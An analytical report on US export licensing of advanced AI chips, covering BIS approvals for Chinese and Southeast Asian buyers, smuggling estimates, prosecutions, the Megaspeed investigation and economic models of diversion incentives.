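Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* correctly reported in November that four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of companies that it believes have links to China's military. But only Tencent, added in January 2025, was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, soon withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June. BIS had approved the sales to those three by 11 May.

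Tencent was on the Pentagon's list and ByteDance was not, but both got 150,000 chips, split equally between Nvidia and AMD, so the listing seems to have made no difference to the amount. That is consistent with the January rule, which excludes companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List but not those on the Pentagon's list. RedState objected that Commerce had ample notice of the Pentagon's view of Tencent. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubted whether Commerce had done "any serious national security review" before approving the sales.

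A link to China's military seems clearly relevant to whether chips might end up in military use, so BIS may have treated two different cases alike. The Defense Department could have objected to the Tencent sales during the review, but its recommendations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it did, or whether Tencent had to accept stricter conditions than ByteDance for the same number of chips.

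The exporters' own risk ratings were all "low", so they could not have helped officials tell these buyers apart. Nvidia gave that rating even to a sale of 40,800 H200s to a company with ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under criminal investigation for possible smuggling. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to that buyer and never will. If officials did sort safer buyers from riskier ones, they must have used their own intelligence or other details in the applications. Commerce told the New York Times, in the article by Dhar, that licensing decisions result from deliberation among several agencies.

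### Earlier releases

Congress has published licence data on Chinese companies before, though mostly on goods other than AI chips. In October 2021 the House committee released figures for Huawei, the telecoms company, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, both of which were on the Entity List. These covered November 2020 to April 2021, and a later set covered early 2022. In 2024 BIS published a six-year summary for all Chinese companies on the Entity List.

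| Buyers | Period | Applications approved | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Nov 2020 – Apr 2021 | 113 (67–69%) | $61 billion |
| SMIC | Nov 2020 – Apr 2021 | 188 (over 90%) | $42 billion |
| Chinese companies on the Entity List | Early 2022 | Rate not given; 8% denied | $23 billion |
| Chinese companies on the Entity List | 2018–2023 | 2,641 (67%) | $335 billion |

The Huawei range comes from two accounts of the same records. Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, a repost of a Reuters article, put the approval rate at 69 per cent. Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* reported 113 approvals out of 169 applications, or 67 per cent.

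In January 2023 Michael McCaul, the committee's chairman, gave a quite different account of what seems to be the same six months, saying that BIS had declined less than 1 per cent of licences, according to ExecutiveGov's *Rep. Mike McCaul Launches Review of Commerce Agency Over Export Control Licenses* (2023). Both accounts can be right. The SMIC approval rate implies at most 208 applications for that company, so there were at most 377 for the two companies together, and less than 1 per cent of those is at most three. But 56 of the Huawei applications did not end in approval, so BIS must have returned or still been considering at least 53 of them. In 2021, therefore, most of the applications that BIS did not approve were also returned or delayed rather than denied.

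Of the 113 approved Huawei licences, 80 were for goods that weren't sensitive and needed a licence only because Huawei was on the Entity List. For SMIC it was 121 of 188. A high approval rate for such goods is weak evidence of how BIS would treat an advanced AI chip.

Approved applications were smaller on average than the rest in both the six-year data and the 2026 records. In the six-year data, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, BIS denied, revoked or returned 1,293 licences or applications worth $545 billion. The approval rate is therefore 67 per cent by number but 38 per cent by value. The average approval was worth about $127 million, against $421 million for the rest. In the 2026 records, the average approved application was for about 42,000 chips, against about 78,000 for all the others. Officials may be warier of large sales, or exporters may ask for more than they expect to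 get. Either way, two countries could have different approval rates just because one country's buyers place larger orders.

The government has responded to these releases in different ways. In 2021 BIS called the figures "an arbitrary snapshot" that risked politicising licensing, Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported. The Commerce Department noted that exporters use only around half of all licences. When McCaul complained about the 2022 approvals, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, replied that the Entity List "is not a blanket embargo" and that several agencies had reviewed the sales, according to The Washington Times' *Hill Republicans fault Biden administration efforts to meet China threats*. In November 2026 a Commerce spokesperson cited the disclosure as evidence of the department's transparency with Congress, Dhar reported.

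### Who applies

BIS's best reply is that exporters rarely apply when they expect a refusal. Foley Hoag made a similar point about Huawei. Such selection can make comparisons between countries worthless.

Approval rates can differ widely between countries even when officials treat similar applications identically. Suppose exporters could make 100 sales in each of two countries, and 60 in each are safe. In both countries, officials approve every safe sale and deny every unsafe one. In the first, exporters apply for all 100 sales, and the approval rate is 60 per cent. In the second, better lawyers talk exporters out of applying for 37 of the unsafe sales, so officials approve 60 out of 63, or 95 per cent.

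Selection can also hide unequal treatment. If officials were much harsher towards one country, exporters might learn to submit only their safest applications for that country, and its approval rate could end up the same as other countries' rates.

But the November records include a large exception to BIS's argument. Nvidia applied to send more than 1.1 million chips to Chinese-owned data centres in Southeast Asia, even though those applications faced a presumption of denial. An application costs little compared with a sale of several hundred thousand chips, so a company might reasonably file one even if it is unlikely to succeed. Nvidia may also have hoped that the new policy on China would extend to Chinese companies elsewhere. So exporters file some applications that are likely to be denied and avoid others, and nobody outside these companies knows how many sales they considered and dropped.

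Some buyers drop out even earlier, because the exporter normally files the application. A data centre in Jakarta that can't interest Nvidia in its order never appears in the records.

### ByteDance in China and in Malaysia

Comparing matched pairs of buyers avoids some of these problems. The closest match in the records is between two cases in which ByteDance was the ultimate owner and the chips were of the same generation. ByteDance's suppliers got licences to send 150,000 chips to China, while BIS returned Nvidia's application to send 508,000 to ByteDance's subsidiary in Malaysia.

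The January rule provides a lawful reason for treating similar applications differently, because BIS limited its milder policy to users located in China or Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that even there, transfers of the same chips between companies face a presumption of denial.

Size could also explain the result, because 508,000 chips is nearly seven times the apparent limit for a single supplier. If BIS also turned down an application for 75,000 chips or fewer for a Chinese-owned data centre abroad, location would be the more likely reason. BIS's stated grounds for returning the Malaysian application would settle the question faster than a search for such a case.

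The returned application kept ByteDance from owning chips in Malaysia but not from using them. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* described a plan for ByteDance to rent 36,000 of Nvidia's newer chips from Aolani Cloud. Nvidia considered this legal as long as the cluster complied with US export controls. ByteDance could thus expect to rent faster chips in Malaysia, where Nvidia had been unable to get a licence to sell it slower ones. The November rule has largely removed this inconsistency. Even if each chip had only the B200's TPP, the cluster would have about 1.3 billion TPP, more than 100 times the level at which an exporter needs a licence.

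### Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

The US treatment of Saudi Arabia and Malaysia has more or less reversed since 2024. Shilov reports in *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East* that in May 2024 the US government was delaying or not answering applications from Nvidia, AMD and others to sell chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Officials worried that buyers would resell the chips to China or let Chinese companies use them remotely. At the time, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent needed no licence. By late November 2026, the Saudi company Humain had permission to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Malaysian companies had just begun to need licences because of much the same worries.

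BIS can defend the difference on several lawful grounds. It considers the risk of diversion through Malaysia higher than normal. Humain accepted security and reporting conditions, and because the Saudi state owns it, Washington knows which government to hold responsible if chips go missing. The law also allows BIS to approve a sale for foreign policy reasons, whether or not the particular bargain is a good one.

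Most of the evidence needed to test that defence is missing. BIS has not published diversion rates by country or the conditions that Humain accepted. The licence requirement for Malaysia was only about two weeks old in early December, so there were hardly any Malaysian decisions to compare with Humain's. A Malaysian company that offered the same safeguards might get the same decision.

The government's stated criteria have also shifted. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that allies could buy AI chips if the data centre and the cloud service each had an approved American operator. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* quoted the testimony. Five months later his department approved sales to Humain and G42, neither of which was American. Testimony is not a regulation, and the department may have decided that licence conditions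 could substitute for American ownership. If so, a Malaysian company could fairly ask what those conditions were.

Comparing Saudi applications over time may be a better test of discretion. They were being delayed in May 2024 but were approved in November 2025, under what seems to have been the same formal policy, so the written policy did little to help a Saudi buyer predict the outcome. This doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, because the president and the buyer's safeguards had changed by then.

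### Local and American data centres

The November rule exempted American-owned data centres, and the difference in treatment between them and other data centres soon became larger in practice than the rule required. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) reported that Nvidia had paused orders from operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that American-owned operators appeared to be exempt.

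Nvidia stopped shipping to these local companies while it worked out how to comply, and told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro not to ship either. BIS had not refused the companies anything. "No one knows how to apply for this licence," an executive at a cloud company complained in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The reported halt did not include Brazil, which has the same licence requirement as the other four countries. Nvidia may have had few Brazilian orders to stop. But if it kept shipping there, buyers under the same rule were treated differently because of a supplier's decision, and records of BIS's licensing decisions would not show it.

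The lawful reason for the exemption is that US authorities can reach an American parent more easily. To check whether this makes American-owned data centres safer, one would need to know how often chips have gone missing from each kind of data centre and how much computing power each rents to Chinese companies. If the rates were similar, the exemption would mostly favour companies for being American. BIS will soon have some of the data, from monthly reports on the American-owned sites and licence applications for the local ones. The reports need not describe a site's security, however.

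### What a statistical test would need

A proper test would start with every AI chip application over several years and for all countries, including those that BIS returned or that the exporter withdrew. For each one, researchers would need to know:

- the destination, and the nationality of the buyer's ultimate parent;
- the chip, the quantity and the total TPP;
- the intended users, including remote ones;
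- the buyer's security measures and any past violations by the parties;
- the outcome, the conditions, the number of days it took and the reason officials recorded.

They could then estimate a model along these lines:

log-odds of approval = a + b × country + c × published criteria

The log-odds express a probability in a form that suits this kind of estimate. The coefficient b measures how much the country still matters after accounting for the published criteria. If b is close to zero for every country, officials are probably applying the criteria evenly. If it is large for, say, Thailand, they are relying on something else. That could be good intelligence about Thai resellers or a trade dispute, and the model can't show which. Researchers could run similar models for waiting times and volume limits, where much of the unequal treatment may be.

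Testing whether similar applications from different countries are treated alike would require many more decided applications than are now available. If the true approval rates for two countries were 95 and 80 per cent, researchers would need about 75 decided applications for each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The November records have 22 in total, and those are not really independent, since officials negotiated conditions with Nvidia for many sales at once. Adjusting for differences in security and customers would require even more applications.

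More licensing data would not fix the problem of sales that exporters never apply for, but an experiment inside the government could avoid it. Experienced licensing officers would review a set of past applications again, with the country's name removed but BIS's assessment of its export controls and cooperation left in. If their decisions differed from the originals mainly for certain countries, the name alone had probably made a difference. Two officers should review each file separately, because officers may often disagree, in which case some apparent favouritism between countries would come from chance differences in which officer got the file. GAO, which already audits BIS's licensing, could oversee the experiment and publish only the totals.

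## Where are AI chips diverted, and what do enforcement records show?

BIS justifies much of its unequal treatment of countries by their risk of diversion. Smugglers almost certainly moved AI chips into China on a large scale in 2024 and 2025, with Malaysia and Singapore as important routes. It is much less clear whether those countries were riskier than others, because nobody has measured diversion consistently across countries.

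### How many chips?

The newest estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* described this gap as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smugglers have good reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, since selling these chips is legal in China.

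Two countries' trade figures can also differ without smuggling if the countries classify the same goods differently, and a server may not contain a controlled chip. The estimate covers only one route, and it could be too low because it misses anything that smugglers declared in China as something other than a server.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also published a count in September. The group used six months of government records and counted only chips the documents explicitly mentioned, so it judged that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

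The most complete estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from April. It puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A B200 counts as a little over two H100s. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI reached it by combining two calculations:

- *Diversion.* Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI discounted this for false or overstated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that public cases capture about a quarter of the total. The result was about 530,000.
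- *Resale.* Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese black-market sellers by the number of chips each sold, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result was about 700,000.

Both calculations depend on guesses. The 25 per cent detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. For resale in 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these figures gives a range of about 8,000 to 1.8 million chips.

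Two unproven cases make up about 89 per cent of the alleged diversion. One involves a group linked to the server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents), and the other involves the Singapore company Megaspeed (111,000). If Megaspeed's chips never left Southeast Asia and only half of the Supermicro servers reached China, the alleged total falls to about 100,000. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which seems too confident given that its own model allows for both possibilities.

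Older estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several can advertise the same ones. Using the listings and press reports, it estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended the estimate to 2025.

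| Estimate | Published | Covers | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, trade data | September 2026 | Servers via Malaysia, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion | – |
| Epoch AI, cases and resale | April 2026 | All routes to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Probably after June 2025 | All routes to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
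| CNAS | June 2025 | All routes, 2024 | About 140,000 chips | About 20,000–800,000 |

The agreement among the last three estimates is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's. The trade data are more independent. In the Supermicro case, $1 billion bought about 56,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the Malaysian gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central figure. The number would be lower if the servers held older chips.

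Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after BIS widened the controls in October 2023. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in written testimony that there was no public evidence of it before then. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million.

### The main US cases

Court records describe the routes in general terms. Typically, a buyer names a customer in a country to which the servers can be exported without a licence, and the servers then go on to China.

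| Case | Made public | Alleged period | Value | Alleged route | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthmade, California | October 2026 | 2023–24 | Over $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Owner indicted and arrested |
| Attempted purchases through Thailand | March 2026 | 2023–24 | About $170 million for the first order | Thailand | Three charged; no sale completed |
| Supermicro-linked group | March 2026 | 2024–25 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted | Taiwan, then elsewhere in Southeast Asia | Three indicted, one of them a fugitive |
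| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | October 2024 – May 2025 | At least $160 million | From US warehouses | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Florida and Alabama group | November 2025 | A little over two years | $3.89 million in payments from China | Thailand, Malaysia | Four charged |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | August 2025 | October 2022 – July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | Two arrested |

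Only the Hao Global case had produced guilty pleas when prosecutors announced it. The figures in the other cases are allegations, and they measure different things. In the Supermicro-linked case, the $2.5 billion is what one Southeast Asian company spent on servers. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that servers worth at least $510 million reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, and that massive quantities went there over the life of the scheme. Some press reports describe the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled, which prosecutors have not alleged.

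The $170 million in the Thai case is the value of chips that the defendants ordered but never received. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the seller noticed that a company in China was involved, and the chipmaker couldn't verify the supposed user in Thailand. The companies' own checks worked in this case. BIS required no licence for Thailand, so it had no application to review.

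Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, allegedly shipped 27 servers worth about $7.6 million to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Kovar (2026) reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies over ten months of 2024.

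In the $160 million case, which began in the United States, buyers falsely claimed that the chips were for American customers or for countries that need no licence, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. In Los Angeles, ALX Solutions allegedly shipped to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but took payment from companies in Hong Kong and China, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The Florida and Alabama case involved only $3.89 million, which Tom's Hardware noted is small when a single chip can cost $20,000 to $50,000. SFist (2025) reported that the route in that case ran through Thailand and Malaysia.

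Asian governments have brought cases too. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia B300s to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that in November, Singapore charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, and Malaysia began investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported hardware.

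### Did chips go through countries that needed a licence?

Nearly all the known routes ran through places where exporters could ship without a licence at the time. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand came under the licence requirement only on 19 November 2026. The Supermicro-linked case is a partial exception, because prosecutors have not named the Southeast Asian country where the buyer was based. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, which came under the requirement in November 2023, are not named in any of the six cases.

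This fits the theory that smugglers choose countries where BIS does not review the sale, but they may simply have gone where the chips were. Malaysia was importing billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware while the United States was holding back nearly all advanced chips from the Gulf. If buyers in both places had diverted 5 per cent of what they received, Malaysia would still have had nearly all the cases. Showing that licensing made the difference would require knowing the share of delivered chips that was diverted in each country, and no such figure exists for the Gulf.

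A licence requirement also helps only if officials examine the buyer. Some applications BIS approved in 2026 involved companies that are hard to find at their registered addresses.

### Suspected fronts in licence applications

BIS cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble Nvidia chips into servers. New York Times reporters who visited its listed address found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a reprint of their article. The company was 17 months old, and its owners had ties to an investment fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. The office of a second approved firm, Maginfra, was also empty, and nobody there had heard of it.

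A third approved firm, Aivres, does exist. Dhar reported that it is a subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese company and had exported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. The applications list all three firms as companies that might handle or install the systems, and the final users were other companies.

RedState quoted the House Foreign Affairs Committee as calling them "possible chip-smuggling fronts". An empty office is weak evidence of smuggling, particularly since exporters had shipped none of the approved chips by the date of the records, but it is much stronger evidence that nobody from BIS had visited. Nvidia says that all its shipments were legal and authorised by the government.

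### Smuggling and remote access

Some of what looks like diversion is legal rental. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. The chips stayed in Malaysia. Such rental may have served a Chinese developer about as well as smuggling would have, but Epoch AI left it out of its estimates.

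Politicians often discuss smuggling and remote rental together. Opening a Senate hearing in December 2026, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited smuggling, third-country intermediaries and "remote access workarounds" in one sentence (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule now requires a licence for large rentals, but it does not make earlier rentals smuggling. The distinction also affects which policy would help. Inspectors can catch smuggling by counting chips, but they cannot detect rentals to Chinese customers this way because the chips stay in the data centre.

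### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed may have smuggled chips, rented computing power to Chinese companies, or both. It began in 2023 as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese games company, and within about two years it was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia's inspectors catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to Bloomberg's reporting as quoted by Epoch AI. That leaves about 50,000, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for, though some may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit.

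Some evidence also supports the innocent explanation. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. A customer of that size could explain why an obscure company needed so many chips, but not where the missing chips are.

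| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| September 2024 | US officials visit a Malaysian data centre run by a subsidiary and find some chips still in boxes |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS and Singapore's authorities inspect the company |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel contacts the investigators |
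| Later | The Justice Department asks Commerce to pause and takes over the case |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List |

Most of these dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The account of the 2024 visit comes from the New York Times, as reported in UDN's Chinese-language article *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*. The boxed chips made officials suspicious, but they found no firm proof.

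The most disputed events took place in August 2025. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed BIS's investigators asking to meet about the case and said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had given him permission to contact them. The investigators refused. Nvidia was itself a possible subject of the inquiry, and some of them feared that the contact could compromise the inquiry, according to International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe*. When they forwarded the email to Kessler, he told them to follow the regulations. The Justice Department later had Commerce suspend its work on the case.

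The New York Times, which first reported the story in November 2026, did not establish that Nvidia's email caused the suspension of the US Commerce probe into Megaspeed or that Nvidia received any favour. Despite its title, NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* also said that neither had been established. Prosecutors may have wanted to protect a criminal case from this kind of contact. Nvidia said it talks to officials to share information and seek guidance.

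BIS can put a company on the Entity List without proving a crime, and other agencies had proposed listing Megaspeed, but the Commerce Department did not act for more than a year. Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off 17 months before BIS listed it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly about the delay ten days before the listing. The delay was part of a wider lull in which BIS had added no companies to the list since October 2025. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that in June 2026 the department was holding off on listing more than 100 Chinese companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

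It is unclear how much the Megaspeed listing adds to existing controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations noted that BIS left off a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explained that separate controls already cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that an application to supply Megaspeed now faces a presumption of denial.

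Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. It says inspections by Nvidia and by the American and Malaysian authorities found no violations, and it has hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The inventory could resolve much of the dispute if outsiders can check it. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted controlled chips and that it will contest the listing. By early December 2026, prosecutors had charged nobody at Megaspeed.

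### The December 2026 hearings

Congress questioned Nvidia's leaders in early December. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, met House members in private on 1 December. Teter appeared before the House committees on 2 December, and Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

Huang told the senators that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. He said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. He also said Teter had stopped sales to Megaspeed after someone blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If so, the inspections were incomplete, which weakens Megaspeed's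 claim that they found nothing.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's account of what he knew about Megaspeed was hard to follow. House members left a private session sceptical of his claim that he had been unaware of concerns about Megaspeed and export controls, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). International Business Times UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reported that two days later he told the Senate he had learned of the investigation in 2024 but first suspected diversion "around 2025". Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025.

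Jensen Huang also had a conflict of interest because of his relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, which lasted from late 2024 to early 2026. He did not report it to Nvidia's board or to the government. US officials disagreed about whether Chinese intelligence had recruited her, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang said he did not believe she was a spy, and China called the accusation groundless.

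Lawmakers said that Teter contradicted Huang's testimony. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought Nvidia's controls suited a video-game chip company better than one whose products affect national security. His criticism is harsh, given that Nvidia's checks helped to stop the Thai orders, but it could still be right, because Nvidia may have examined an unknown buyer more closely than its largest customer in the region.

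### Checks, penalties and delays

BIS seldom checks a buyer on site before approving a sale and has little capacity to check where chips end up afterwards. Reports and court papers on AI chips describe three US inspections after delivery: the 2024 visit in Malaysia, the 2025 check on Megaspeed in Singapore, and one at a warehouse used by the buyer in the Supermicro-linked case. Prosecutors say the smugglers had stocked that warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that were already in China.

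In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated on-site inspections as highly effective but too costly for routine use. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be there. BIS has records of total shipments to a buyer, but most buyers don't have to keep an inventory log that inspectors could compare with those records. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald thought would still leave the agency short of resources. Researchers are working on ways for a chip to confirm its own location, but for now investigators rely on paperwork.

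Conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, and a company can owe twice what it gained from smuggling in penalties. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* quoted the government's claim that fines in export control cases had risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. That figure covers all kinds of exports, and one or two very large settlements could account for most of such a rise.

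The joint statement also reported 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The six cases in the table above have 17 defendants in total (16 people and one company), so they are probably the same six. If so, they are the government's entire public record of chip smuggling prosecutions in that period, and six cases are too few to support a ranking of countries.

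Charges come long after the conduct they cover. In both the Los Angeles and Thai cases, 34 months passed between the first alleged act and the charges. Earthmade's owner was arrested about two to three years after the alleged shipments. The Texas case was much faster, with guilty pleas a year after the scheme began. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) observed in *5G CATS* that in cases like these, investigators reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. The chips can do much of their useful work in that time. A licensing officer who relies on court records in late 2026 therefore sees mostly the smuggling routes of 2023 to 2025.

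### What case counts measure

The number of diverted chips that come to light in a country depends on three things:

chips found = chips delivered × share diverted × share of diversion detected

Suppose two countries each receive 100,000 chips:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share diverted | 2% | 4% |
| Chips diverted | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share detected | 50% | 10% |
| Chips found | 1,000 | 400 |

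Country B has twice as much diversion, but anyone who goes by the cases will think that country A is the problem.

Detection varies for reasons that have little to do with a country's honesty. The Thai case began when Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal agents, according to The Daily Signal, so a similar scheme through a less watchful supplier might never have reached court. American prosecutors also find it far easier to charge people they can arrest. All six US cases involve defendants in the United States, and a deal between a Malaysian reseller and a Chinese buyer could go unnoticed. Once investigators have found one scheme in Malaysia, they also have contacts, records and good reason to look there again.

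Prosecuting smugglers can make a country look worse, because each case adds to its record of diversion. Taiwan's nine indictments and Singapore's charges have this effect, although they are also evidence that both governments enforce the rules. A country that never investigates will have no cases on record, even if chips are being diverted through it.

This makes it hard to judge BIS's list of five higher-risk countries from public evidence. Court cases, press investigations and trade data support Malaysia's place on the list, and the trade data don't depend on where investigators looked. Singapore and Thailand appear in several prosecutions, but none of the six US cases names Indonesia or Brazil. Taiwan is not on the list, although it appears in one of the six cases and has brought a large case of its own. BIS may have intelligence about Brazil that has not been used in court, or it may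 have counted Taiwan's prosecutions in Taiwan's favour, but it has not published either reason.

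## Does uneven licensing make companies more or less likely to comply?

Uneven licensing probably has both effects. It gives smugglers a reason to use the country with the weakest checks, and it makes law-abiding companies turn down business that the rules allow. The evidence for the second effect is better, partly because cancelled contracts become public more often than smuggling does. But no study seems to separate the effects of inconsistent licensing from those of strict licensing, for AI chips or other goods.

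### When does diversion pay?

Suppose a reseller has lawfully bought a server and could sell it to a Chinese company that isn't allowed to have it. The reseller makes a gain if it gets away with the sale and pays a penalty if it doesn't. If p is the chance of being caught, diversion pays when:

(1 − p) × gain > p × penalty

Take a gain of 1 and a penalty of 5. These numbers are illustrative, as are the values of p in the table:

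| Enforcement | p | Expected profit from diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Even: both countries | 0.20 | 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20 |
| Uneven: country A | 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.25 = +0.70 |
| Uneven: country B | 0.35 | 0.65 − 1.75 = −1.10 |

The average p is 0.20 in both scenarios. Diversion loses money in every country when enforcement is even, but uneven enforcement makes it profitable in country A, and a smuggler needs only one such country.

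Uneven enforcement isn't always worse, though. With these numbers, diversion pays whenever p is below one in six. If the authorities can manage an average p of only 0.10, enforcing the rules evenly leaves diversion profitable in both countries (+0.40). Putting most of the inspectors in country B, so that p is 0.01 in A and 0.19 in B, would stop it in B (−0.14). That helps only if the smugglers in B don't move to A, but setting up a new company in a neighbouring country costs very little compared with a shipment of servers.

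Even if BIS requires the same paperwork in two countries, p can differ between them. Suppose BIS catches 5 per cent of smugglers in each country through the documents it asks for. The local customs service and police catch none of the rest in country A, but 32 per cent of the rest in country B. Overall, p is then 0.05 in country A and about 0.35 in country B, as in the table. To raise p to 0.35 in country A through licensing alone, BIS would have to examine applicants there far more closely than applicants in country B. Deterring smugglers equally in both countries can therefore require stricter licensing in one of them, which is probably the best argument for treating countries differently.

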